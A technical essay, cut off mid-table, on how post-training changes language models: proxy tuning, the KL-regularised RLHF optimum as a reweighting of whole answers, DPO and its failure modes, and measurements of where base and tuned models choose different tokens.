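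If a model refuses harmful requests after only its output layer is retrained, the frozen layers must already recognise those requests. This supports the claim that the ability came from pre-training, but it does not mean that refusal is only a preference for certain words. If the model gets a sum wrong, accuracy alone does not show whether the frozen layers never computed the correct digit or encoded it in a form that a linear map cannot extract.

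Chen and colleagues also tried a method closer to the original matrix scaling. They trained a linear map that takes the base model's highest logits, with the others set to zero, and predicts how each logit should change. In exact arithmetic, the full set of logits contains as much information as the internal state, but discarding the lower ones loses some of it. With this map, Llama 2 7B's accuracy on GSM8K was 0.111, compared with 0.140 for the new output layer, and its TruthfulQA score was 0.46, compared with 0.66. Toxic and harmful answers again fell to zero.

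This map has the advantage of working on other models with the same vocabulary. When Chen and colleagues applied the map from the 7B model to Llama 2 13B without further training, GSM8K accuracy rose from 0.066 to 0.168. TruthfulQA rose from 0.23 to 0.55, the same score the 13B model reached with its own new output layer. At least part of what post-training changed in the smaller model therefore helped the larger one.

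### Proxy tuning: weights from smaller models

A linear map is one way to compute weights from the context. Another is the small language model that Hiranandani and colleagues settled on. They had first considered a full matrix relating every token to every other, but it would have had far too many entries to estimate from a modest amount of text, so they kept only the diagonal, which holds one weight per token.

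Proxy tuning obtains such weights from two existing models and requires no new training if a small chat model and its base version are available. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, run a large base model alongside both of them. At each step, they subtract the small base model's logits from the small chat model's and add the difference to the large model's logits. In terms of probabilities,

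$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;p_{\text{large}}(y\mid x)\;\frac{q_{\text{small}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{small}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $p$ stands for a base model and $q$ for a chat model. The weight on a token is the ratio of its probabilities under the two small models.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, developed the same formula independently. They illustrate it with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Suppose that only three answers are possible, with the following invented probabilities:

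| | 1955 | Paris | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small base model | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Small chat model | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| Weight | 0.04 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Large base model | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| Large base model, reweighted | 3% | 87% | 10% |

The small chat model favours places as answers, but it doesn't favour the correct place over others. The large base model gives the correct city a higher probability than the wrong one, but its most likely answer is the year. Reweighting combines the form of answer from the small models with the knowledge in the large one.

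Liu and colleagues used the 7B versions of Llama 2 to steer the 13B and 70B base models. All figures below are percentages. AlpacaFarm is a set of open-ended instructions.

| Model | AlpacaFarm win rate | GSM8K | Toxic answers | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Chat | 82.5 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 55.9 | 81.3 |
| 13B base | 2.1 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
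| 13B proxy-tuned | 83.4 | 26.4 | 0.1 | 57.4 | 82.0 |
| 13B Chat | 87.3 | 32.4 | 0.0 | 61.6 | 80.4 |
| 70B base | 3.7 | 9.6 | 67.4 | 42.3 | 53.9 |
| 70B proxy-tuned | 88.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 | 59.2 | 85.1 |
| 70B Chat | 90.4 | 51.8 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 79.6 |

Proxy tuning closed a reported 91% of the gap between the base and chat models at 13B, and 88% at 70B. These averages are less impressive than they sound because the 7B chat model alone scores almost as well on several of the tests. By the same calculation, it closes about 87% of the gap at 13B and about 76% at 70B. GSM8K is more informative because model size affects scores more on that test. There, proxy tuning closed 77% of the gap at 13B but only 53% at 70B.

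Liu and colleagues also found that in equations on GSM8K, proxy tuning raised the probability of the chosen token by 0.131 on average to the left of the equals sign and by 0.056 to the right. The left side sets up the calculation and the right side gives its result, so the small models contributed more to the choice of steps than to the arithmetic. On TruthfulQA, the largest increases in probability were for words in phrases such as "There is no scientific" and "is a common myth".

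The method was less useful when the small model had learned a new field. Liu and colleagues steered the 13B base model with a 7B model that had further training on code, and the combination solved 65.7% of the problems in one programming test. The 7B code model alone solved 68.9%. The larger model's general pre-training apparently added little here.

### Proxy tuning for reasoning

More recent work applies the formula to models that learned to reason at length. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used small Qwen2.5 models trained with RLVR directly from the base model, and compared the results with a 32B model trained the same way. The table gives percent accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and AIME 2024, a much harder competition.

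| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 32B base | 68.6 | 3.3 |
| steered by the 1.5B pair | 73.7 | 12.5 |
| steered by the 7B pair | 79.0 | 16.4 |
| steered by the 14B pair | 80.7 | 18.3 |
| 32B after RLVR | 81.3 | 27.6 |

With the 14B pair, the steered model recovered 95% of the improvement on MATH500 but only 62% on AIME. It also did better than the 14B RLVR model alone, which scored 78.2% on MATH500 and 14.4% on AIME. Smaller pairs helped less, although the 1.5B pair was at a disadvantage because it was trained with a different prompt.

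Steering closes less of the gap when the small model is very small and the target is very strong. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) steered Qwen2.5 32B with a 1.5B model trained on DeepSeek R1's long reasoning. Across six tests in mathematics, science and code, this closed 45% of the gap to a 32B model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of reasoning, but 30% of the gap to one fine-tuned on 800,000.

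The small pair can come from a different family than the large model. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) works with bytes, so the models can have different vocabularies. Its method steered Llama 3.1 8B with a pair of 1B OLMo 2 models, and the steered model consistently beat both the Llama base model and the small chat model. *ProxyThinker* (2025) applies the formula to questions about images and multiplies the logit difference by an adjustable strength. At the best setting, a 7B reasoning model raised a larger base model to the level of a 32B reasoning model on some tests. Much higher settings made the results resemble those of the small model. *Proxy OPD* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on a small model, then reuses the change to train a larger one.

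Proxy tuning computes its weights with a complex rule. For Llama 2, the rule consists of two networks with 7 billion parameters each, which together have over 100 times as many parameters as the new output layer. Proxy tuning tests whether the change from base to chat model depends on model size. If weights from a pair of small models work well on a large model, a small model must be able to learn much of that change, and the large model's additional knowledge must come from its own pre-training.

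Mitchell and colleagues tested this division by combining pre-training at one size with fine-tuning at another. A larger base model mainly made the answers more accurate, while weights from a larger fine-tuned model mainly made them more helpful. Replacing a small fine-tuned model with a large one improved factual accuracy, and a large base model with weights from a small pair achieved nearly 70% of that gain on average. In their theory, the weights apply to complete answers, so their token-by-token rescaling is an approximation.

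## Preference tuning as a reweighting of whole answers

Proxy tuning multiplies a large model's probabilities by a ratio taken from two smaller models. The mathematics of preference tuning gives a reason such a ratio could be the right weight. For any reward, the ideal result of RLHF is the reference model with each complete answer reweighted according to its reward, so an ideally tuned model would have the form of a recalibration. But these weights apply to whole answers, while a language model generates one token at a time.

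### The best trade-off between reward and divergence

Write $J(\pi)$ for the quantity that RLHF maximises, the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. For a prompt $x$, the distribution over answers that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

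*EXACT* (2026) derives this with a Lagrange multiplier, which keeps the sum of the probabilities at one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another must not change $J$, so $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ must be the same for every answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives the formula.

A second proof also shows what a model loses by missing the optimum. Taking logarithms of the formula gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into $J$ gives

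$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. Any other model's objective value is lower by $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$.

Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle, and the reference model can give only three answers. A is vague, B is correct but curt, and C gives clear steps. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so with $\beta=1$ their weights are 1, 2.72 and 7.39.

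| Model | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Optimum | 28% | 38% | 34% | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Always C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 |

Always writing C earns the most reward, but the penalty exceeds that reward because the reference model writes C only one time in ten. At the optimum, B is slightly more common than C, although C has the higher reward. Halving $\beta$ squares the weights and changes the three probabilities to 7%, 27% and 66%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum puts nearly all the probability on C, and as $\beta$ grows, the optimum approaches the reference model. No value of $\beta$ can introduce an answer to which the reference model gives a probability of exactly zero because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, the KL penalty keeps that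 probability at zero.

### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. For $e^{r/\beta}$ to be a probability, no reward can be above zero. If rewards have an upper limit, subtracting that limit from all of them ensures this and changes only $Z$. In the kettle example, subtracting 2 gives likelihoods of 0.14, 0.37 and 1. If these were the chances that each answer would satisfy the user, $\pi^*$ would be the distribution of the reference model's answers given that the user was satisfied.

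Under this reading, one can sample from the optimum without training the language model by drawing an answer from the reference model, keeping it with a probability equal to its likelihood, and otherwise drawing again. In the example, about 29% of the drawn answers are kept, and they appear in exactly the same proportions as in the optimum. Korbak and colleagues mention a simpler version, in which a filter discards every unacceptable answer.

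*Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a reward that only distinguishes success (0) from failure (−1). A small $\beta$ then makes failures very unlikely, and the optimal model is nearly the reference model conditioned on success. More generally, *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) proves that if the reward depends only on an answer's class, the optimal model changes the total probability of each class but not the proportions within it. For example, if a reward scored only correctness, the optimal model would write its correct solutions in the same mix of styles as the reference model. Any change in that mix would have to come from something other than the reward, such as imperfect training.

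Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to defend the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy would be to write only the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They concede that in translation or summarisation one might want only the best output. They reply that a full distribution lets us measure the model's uncertainty, and that a model's most probable output is often poor.

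### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solve the formula for the reward. Write $\rho^*(y)$ for the factor by which the optimum multiplies the reference model's probability of an answer $y$. The reward is then

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log Z(x)+\beta\log\rho^*(y)$$

$Z$ is a sum over every possible answer and is too expensive to compute for a real model. However, the loss for reward models, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, uses only the difference between two rewards. Both contain the same $\beta\log Z$, so it cancels from the probability that a person prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$:

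$$\mathbb{P}(y_c\succ y_r)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho^*(y_c)}{\rho^*(y_r)}\right)$$

Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model being trained and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss. In the kettle example, the optimum multiplies C's probability by 3.43 and B's by 1.26. The logarithms of these factors differ by 1, as the rewards do, so people should prefer C to B in 73% of comparisons. DPO works in the other direction, starting from the comparisons and adjusting the model until its probability ratios predict them.

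One can therefore also treat the trained model as a reward model, with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as its implicit reward. The scale of this reward is ambiguous. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that DPO's $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty divided by the noise in people's judgements. A value of 0.1 could mean a penalty of 0.1 with a noise level of 1, or a penalty of 0.2 with a noise level of 2.

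### The next-token weight looks ahead

To write from $\pi^*$ one token at a time, a model needs the total probability of all the complete answers that each token could lead to. Let $h$ be the answer so far and $v$ a possible next token. Adding up $\pi^*$ over every answer that begins with $h$ and then $v$ gives

$$\pi^*(v\mid x,h)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid x,h)\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid x,h,v\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid x,h\big]}$$

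The denominator is the same for every token, so the weight on $v$ is proportional to the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over everything the reference model might write after $v$. The rule from the temperature discussion, which spread a change in confidence over an answer's tokens, is the special case in which the reward takes only two values.

Even when the reward only counts tokens, the right weight for a token depends on what is likely to follow it. If each exclamation mark earns one point, the right weight for the opening "Great" depends on how many exclamation marks the reference model tends to write after it. Fixed token weights would be exact only if the choice of a token had no effect on the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the rest of the answer.

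*Collab* (2025) notes that the exact value of each possible next token is unavailable in practice, so methods that reweight tokens during writing have to approximate it. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) weights each token by the exponential of the expected reward, whereas the exact weight is the expected exponential of the reward. Suppose one token leads to a reward of 1 for certain and another leads to 0 or 2 with equal probability. With $\beta=1$, the exact weights are 2.72 and 4.19, because the exponential rises more between rewards of 1 and 2 than between 0 and 1. The simpler rule gives both tokens the same weight. It solves a different problem, in which the KL penalty applies to one token at a time.

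Over a complete answer, the averages cancel, because each step's denominator is the previous step's numerator. The logarithms of the token ratios $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ therefore add up to $r/\beta-\log Z$. At a single token, the log-ratio measures how much that token improved the prospects of the whole answer. Researchers sometimes use such ratios to decide which tokens deserve credit, but *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) points out that this interpretation requires the tuned model to be the optimum. For an arbitrary pair of models, a token can have a large ratio without being useful.

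### Sharpening answers and sharpening tokens

The earlier example of two openings shows how much the look-ahead can matter. A model begins with A 60% of the time and B 40%, and A has ten equally likely continuations while B has one. If the reward is the logarithm of the answer's probability under this model and $\beta=1$, the weight $e^{r/\beta}$ equals that probability, so the optimum squares the probability of every complete answer and rescales the results to sum to 1.

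Each of the ten answers that begin with A has a probability of 0.06, and the one that begins with B has a probability of 0.40. The look-ahead weights on the two openings are therefore 0.06 for A and 0.40 for B. Squaring the probabilities token by token, which is the same as using a temperature of 0.5, instead weights each opening by its own probability, 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
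| Original share | 60% | 40% |
| Weight, token by token | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Share, token by token | 69% | 31% |
| Weight, whole answers | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Share, whole answers | 18% | 82% |

The reward only sharpens the model's own distribution over whole answers, but this reverses the order of the first tokens, making B more likely than A. A temperature applied to tokens can never do this.

*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) raises the probabilities of complete answers to the fourth power. It estimates the look-ahead by sampling continuations from the model, by default eight for each of eight candidate tokens. A preference-tuned network has to produce its next-token probabilities in a single pass, so training must teach it to predict the result of such a search. A simple rule for whole answers can therefore require a complicated change to the network. The reward may be complicated too, since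 the reward model is typically a language model itself.

### Where the formula stops applying

The formula describes the best of all possible distributions, but Korbak and colleagues note that the network being trained may not be able to represent it. Training is also an approximate search. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the answer, while the KL penalty applies at every token. The training algorithm therefore has to estimate from many samples which tokens helped.

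More importantly for a comparison with the base model, the reference model is usually the SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model where they have it, and otherwise fine-tune a reference model on the preferred answers. A perfectly tuned chat model would therefore be a reweighted SFT model. Whether it is also a simple reweighting of the base model depends on what supervised fine-tuning did, which the formula doesn't describe. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the divergence from the example answers to the model. With unlimited examples and a sufficiently flexible network, it would reproduce the distribution of the examples, whichever base model it started from.

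Lambert reports that some recent recipes drop the KL penalty. If a single answer has the highest reward, the optimum is then to write only that answer. If many answers share the highest reward, as correct solutions do in RLVR, any mixture of them is optimal, so the objective does not determine a unique result. The model that training produces depends on when training stops, how large its steps are and which answers it samples. We can still divide this model's probabilities by those of the starting model, but we can no longer predict the ratios from the reward.

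### How far trained models are from the optimum

With the share of raters who preferred each answer, we can calculate what perfect preference tuning would do. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, show that if a share $\alpha$ of people prefer $y_c$ to $y_r$, the optimum satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_c\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_r\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

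Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer at least as much probability as the other. Even a perfectly tuned model can get some pairs wrong. In the kettle example, the reference model writes B three times as often as C. With $\beta=1$, the preference for C multiplies the ratio of C to B by 2.72, which raises it only to 0.91, so B is still more likely. With $\beta=0.5$, the ratio rises to 2.46, and C becomes more likely.

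The table compares real models with this ideal on the AlpacaFarm validation data, in percent. The first two models were trained with DPO and the other two with RLHF. Each ideal figure is the median over a range of values of $\beta$. The last two columns correct for length, because people often prefer longer answers, and longer answers have lower probabilities.

| Model | Actual | Ideal | Actual, length-corrected | Ideal, length-corrected |
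|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42 | 99 | 54 | 98 |
| Tülu 2 7B DPO | 42 | 99 | 53 | 97 |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40 | 93 | 54 | 73 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40 | 99 | 53 | 97 |

The gap is very large, but it probably overstates how badly training went, because these models learned from other or undisclosed preference data. The calculation also treats a preference as almost certain when all the raters agreed, which raises the ideal figure.

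Chen, Malladi and colleagues avoided the first problem by training three models with DPO themselves and testing them on the training pairs. When the loss on held-out data was at its lowest, DPO had corrected less than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the gap in pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly. The loss for a pair starts at 0.69. If the rejected answer is $e^{c}$ times as likely as the preferred one under the reference model, the ranking changes only when the loss falls to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta=0.1$, that threshold is 0.31 for $c=10$ but only 0.007 for $c=50$, and the log-probabilities of two long answers can easily differ by 50.

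A model can improve a lot while most of its rankings stay wrong. Chen, Malladi and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. In their experiments, it rose with the win rate only while the model was close to the reference model. Later in training, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), DPO raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 from 13.5% to 25.1%.

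Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if the RLHF optimum ranks every preferred answer first. This seems too strong, because the derivation of DPO uses the difference in rewards, not the ranking. In the kettle example with $\beta=1$, the RLHF optimum fails their condition because B is more common than C. But if 73% of comparisons favour C, the DPO loss for that pair is lowest when the ratio of C to B is 0.91, the same as at the RLHF optimum. Yang and colleagues are right that developers may not want the preferred answer to remain less common. Their alternative adds a margin to the loss to push preferred answers ahead, which gives it a different target from RLHF's, and it reached a win rate of 26.6%.

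Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that, with enough comparisons, DPO finds the RLHF optimum if the network can represent the true reward through its probability ratios. If it cannot, DPO finds the closest reward that the network can represent, where closeness depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

Their counterexample has three answers with rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a reference model that gives each a third of the probability. The network has one parameter $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It can therefore make the first answer more likely only by making the second less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third, DPO raises $\theta$ to fit them. With $\beta=1$ and no other comparisons, the result is:

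| Model | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 0 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| One-parameter network after DPO | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| Unrestricted optimum | 24% | 67% | 9% | 1.58 |

DPO has made the best answer the least likely, although every comparison was accurate. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have lowered $\theta$ and raised the average reward. Real networks also cannot set every probability independently, because the possible prompts and answers far outnumber their billions of parameters.

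Gopalan and colleagues modified DPO by adding an adjustable term for each answer in the training data, to account for the part of the reward that the network cannot express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% with the modification. DPO left a lot of room for improvement on this test, but the higher accuracy does not prove that the modified model is closer to the optimum.

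### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss only compares the probability ratios of the two answers, so training can lower it by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. Suppose the data in the kettle example compare only B and C. A model that writes A 98% of the time then has the same loss as the optimum, provided it keeps the right ratio between the probabilities of B and C.

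In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the probability of preferred answers "likelihood displacement". Such a fall can be consistent with the formula, because at the optimum an answer gains probability only if its reward is above $\beta\log Z$. For example, B fell from 30% to 27% when $\beta$ was 0.5, although people prefer it to A. Which answers gain the lost probability matters more than the fall itself.

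Razin and colleagues used DPO to train small models to prefer one single-token answer over another on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" gained. Other cases were harmless. For example, training Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" made it write "Yes" less often, but mainly in favour of variants such as "yes".

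In their explanation, training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" pushes its internal state in the direction of the output layer's row for "No" minus its row for "Never". The subtraction removes much of what the two rows have in common, probably including their negative meaning, and the remainder can point towards "Yes". In the formula for the optimum, by contrast, "Yes" could gain on "No" only if it had the higher reward.

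The effect can partly undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write two answers to each unsafe request, labelled refusals as preferable and trained each model on its own answers. The refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so the training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another.

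Some of the researchers who developed DPO have replied that preferred answers should become less likely. *From r to Q* (2024) starts from the common practice of first fine-tuning on the preferred answers. If the reference model then matches their distribution, the average change in their log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

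This is never positive, so any change to the model lowers the average. When the researchers skipped the fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of the preferred answers stayed above zero. The argument explains why a decline is normal after SFT, but not why the lost probability goes to answers with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in base models that had no SFT. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test data as well as training data.

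Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is often harmless in general instruction tuning, where DPO has a good record. For the refusal data, they measured how similar the model's internal states were for the two answers in each pair and kept only the least similar 5% of pairs. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rate, whereas training on the full dataset had lowered it. The filtering also worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. Neither dataset favoured compliance over refusal, so the reward alone cannot explain why they had opposite effects.

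## Where base and tuned models choose different tokens

The formula for the ideal preference-tuned model gives a weight to every token in every context, but we can't tell from it how many of these weights are far from 1. To find out, researchers compare a base model with its tuned version at each position of an answer. It is well established that the two agree at most positions, but a count of tokens is not enough to support some researchers' conclusion that tuning makes only a superficial change.

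### Ranking the chat model's tokens

In the method Lin and colleagues developed in 2023, the chat model answers a prompt by greedy decoding. For each token of the answer, the researchers give the base model the prompt and the preceding tokens of the answer, then check where it ranks the chat model's token. They call a position unshifted if the token ranks first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

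Lin, Ravichander and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 1,000 prompts. The base model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The other 7.8% of positions count as shifted. Their paper gives the shifted share as 5–7% for three pairs of models of about this size, but their project page, *Alignment as Token Distribution Shifts* (2023), gives 5–8%, which includes the Llama 2 result.

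Changing only the temperature would have left every position unshifted, so these figures are further evidence against the strict temperature hypothesis. Some of the marginal positions may be near-ties, where the base model gave two tokens, for example, 31% and 30%. But the method also misses some changes, because a position counts as unshifted even if tuning raises the probability of the base model's first choice from 40% to 99%.

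Many of the shifted tokens were words that structure an answer or set its tone, such as "However", "Thank", "Here" and the start of "Remember". Others expressed caution or refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Words that carried facts were mostly unshifted, including "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length in one answer. Lin and colleagues concluded that the knowledge comes from the base model and that tuning mainly teaches an assistant's style, so they tried supplying the style with a prompt.

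The two models differed most at the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's choice had an average rank better than fifth in the base model, and late in the answer its base probability was close to 1. One likely reason is that an answer beginning "Thank you for asking! The" already sounds like an assistant, so the base model, which is trained to continue text, will continue in that style. Another, based on the look-ahead formula from the previous section, is that later tokens have less influence on the reward once the opening has settled whether the answer complies or refuses, so their weights should be closer to 1.

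Of the three tuned models, only Llama 2 Chat went through RLHF after SFT. Vicuna 7B (also built on Llama 2) and Mistral 7B Instruct had only SFT. All three had similar shares of shifted positions, so SFT alone seems enough to produce a change of this size. The figures for Llama 2 Chat do not show how much RLHF added.

### Supervised fine-tuning shifts more tokens than reinforcement learning

In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) used the same method to compare SFT with reinforcement learning. They turned programming-contest problems into everyday word problems with checkable answers, then trained models either with SFT on worked solutions or with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each attempt with the average of its group.

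| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

After SFT, the shifted tokens included many words from task descriptions, such as "requested", "allowed" and "grid". After GRPO, they included more words about calculation, such as "count", "sum" and "determined".

GRPO shifted fewer tokens than SFT but improved performance more. For Qwen3 8B, SFT raised the average score on general reasoning tests from 60.2% to 61.7%, and GRPO raised it to 63.8%.

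The starting models had already been through post-training, so the table shows the effect of one more round, not the difference between a base model and a chat model. The SFT and GRPO runs also differed in size, with SFT using five times the learning rate and running for about 1,500 steps, compared with 190 for GRPO. The GRPO reward checked the final answer, so those results are about RLVR and are not direct evidence about preference tuning.

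Even with equal amounts of training, we would expect SFT to shift more tokens than GRPO. SFT trains the model on text it didn't generate, and the loss is largest for the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. A token with a probability of 0.1% adds 6.9 to the loss, while one with a probability of 50% adds 0.7. GRPO can reinforce only tokens that the model has sampled. If a token has a probability of 0.1% at a given position, it would appear there in fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight attempts, so training can rarely reward it.

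### Where RLVR changes the probabilities

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied RLVR in more detail in *Sparse but Critical*, starting from true base models. They mainly compared Qwen2.5 32B with two RLVR versions of it. One came from SimpleRL, a recipe that limits how far the model can move from its starting point. The other came from DAPO, which has no KL penalty and allows larger increases in a token's probability at each update. The models answered problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions, 32 times each.

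The researchers looked at whole next-token distributions, not just ranks. They measured the difference between the two models at each position with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two:

$$D_{\text{JS}}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions, unlike the KL divergence, and never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69. It is 0.10 between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. In their closer analysis, Meng and colleagues count a position as strongly changed if the divergence is above 0.10.

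On AIME 2024, the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions in the DAPO model's answers and more than 98% in the SimpleRL model's. Qwen3 8B, Mistral Small 24B and a 7B mathematics model showed the same pattern.

The measurement makes the models look more alike than they are because the researchers compared the distributions after cutting less probable tokens. They sampled with a top-p setting of 0.7, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a combined probability of 70%. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the base model gives one of them 75% while the tuned model gives it 99%. The cut raises both figures to 100%, so the measured divergence is zero, while the divergence between the original distributions is about 0.08. When Meng and colleagues repeated the calculation on estimates of the full distributions, the divergence was still near zero at the vast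 majority of positions, so the cut does not explain the main result.

The changes were concentrated at the start of an answer, with a smaller rise at the end, where the model formats its result and stops. SimpleRL mostly changed tokens where the base model's predictions were uncertain. DAPO also changed some tokens where they were confident.

A token's identity did not determine whether its probability changed. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at positions where the base and tuned models differed strongly, but the models hardly differed at most of its occurrences, so a fixed weight per token cannot describe the changes.

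At the strongly changed positions, the tuned model's top token was usually one that the base model already favoured:

| Tuned model's top token, at strongly changed positions | SimpleRL | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| In the base model's top three | over 90% | over 80% |
| Base probability below 1% | almost none | about 5% |

About 30% of these tokens were already the base model's first choice, so RLVR had changed only the probabilities there. Combining these figures with the earlier ones, we estimate that RLVR made a large change in favour of a token outside the base model's top three at fewer than 3.5% of all positions with DAPO and fewer than 0.2% with SimpleRL. But Meng and colleagues warn that such cases may matter disproportionately, since the stronger model had more of them.

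The training rule helps explain why unlikely tokens rarely become the most likely choice. In each round of updates, DAPO stops rewarding an increase once a token's probability reaches 1.28 times its old value. A token at 50% can therefore gain 14 percentage points before reaching this limit, while a token at 1% can gain only 0.28. When the researchers lowered the limit to 1.2 for the 7B mathematics model, RLVR changed fewer positions and promoted fewer unlikely tokens.

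They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B with SFT on 42,000 examples. This changed more positions than DAPO did. The changes occurred throughout the answer and more often promoted tokens from outside the base model's top three. In a separate comparison with equal data and steps, SFT moved the model's parameters about 2.4 times as far as reinforcement learning did for the 32B model and 7 times as far for the 7B model. The contrast between SFT and GRPO in *The Imitation Game* is therefore unlikely to be due only to the longer SFT run.

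### Swapping tokens between models

To test whether the changed positions account for the better scores, Meng and colleagues had the two models write answers together. At each step, they computed the divergence between the models' next-token distributions. The main model supplied the token if the divergence was below a threshold, and the other model supplied it if the divergence was above. The thresholds for Qwen2.5 32B ranged from 0.03 to 0.10.

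The table counts only swaps that changed the token, because the second model often picked the same token as the main model. Accuracy is in percent.

| Test | Main model | Tokens from | Share replaced | Number per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Base | SimpleRL | 3.9% | 38 | 8.2 | over 25 |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base | 5.0% | 29 | 25.5 | under 8.3 |
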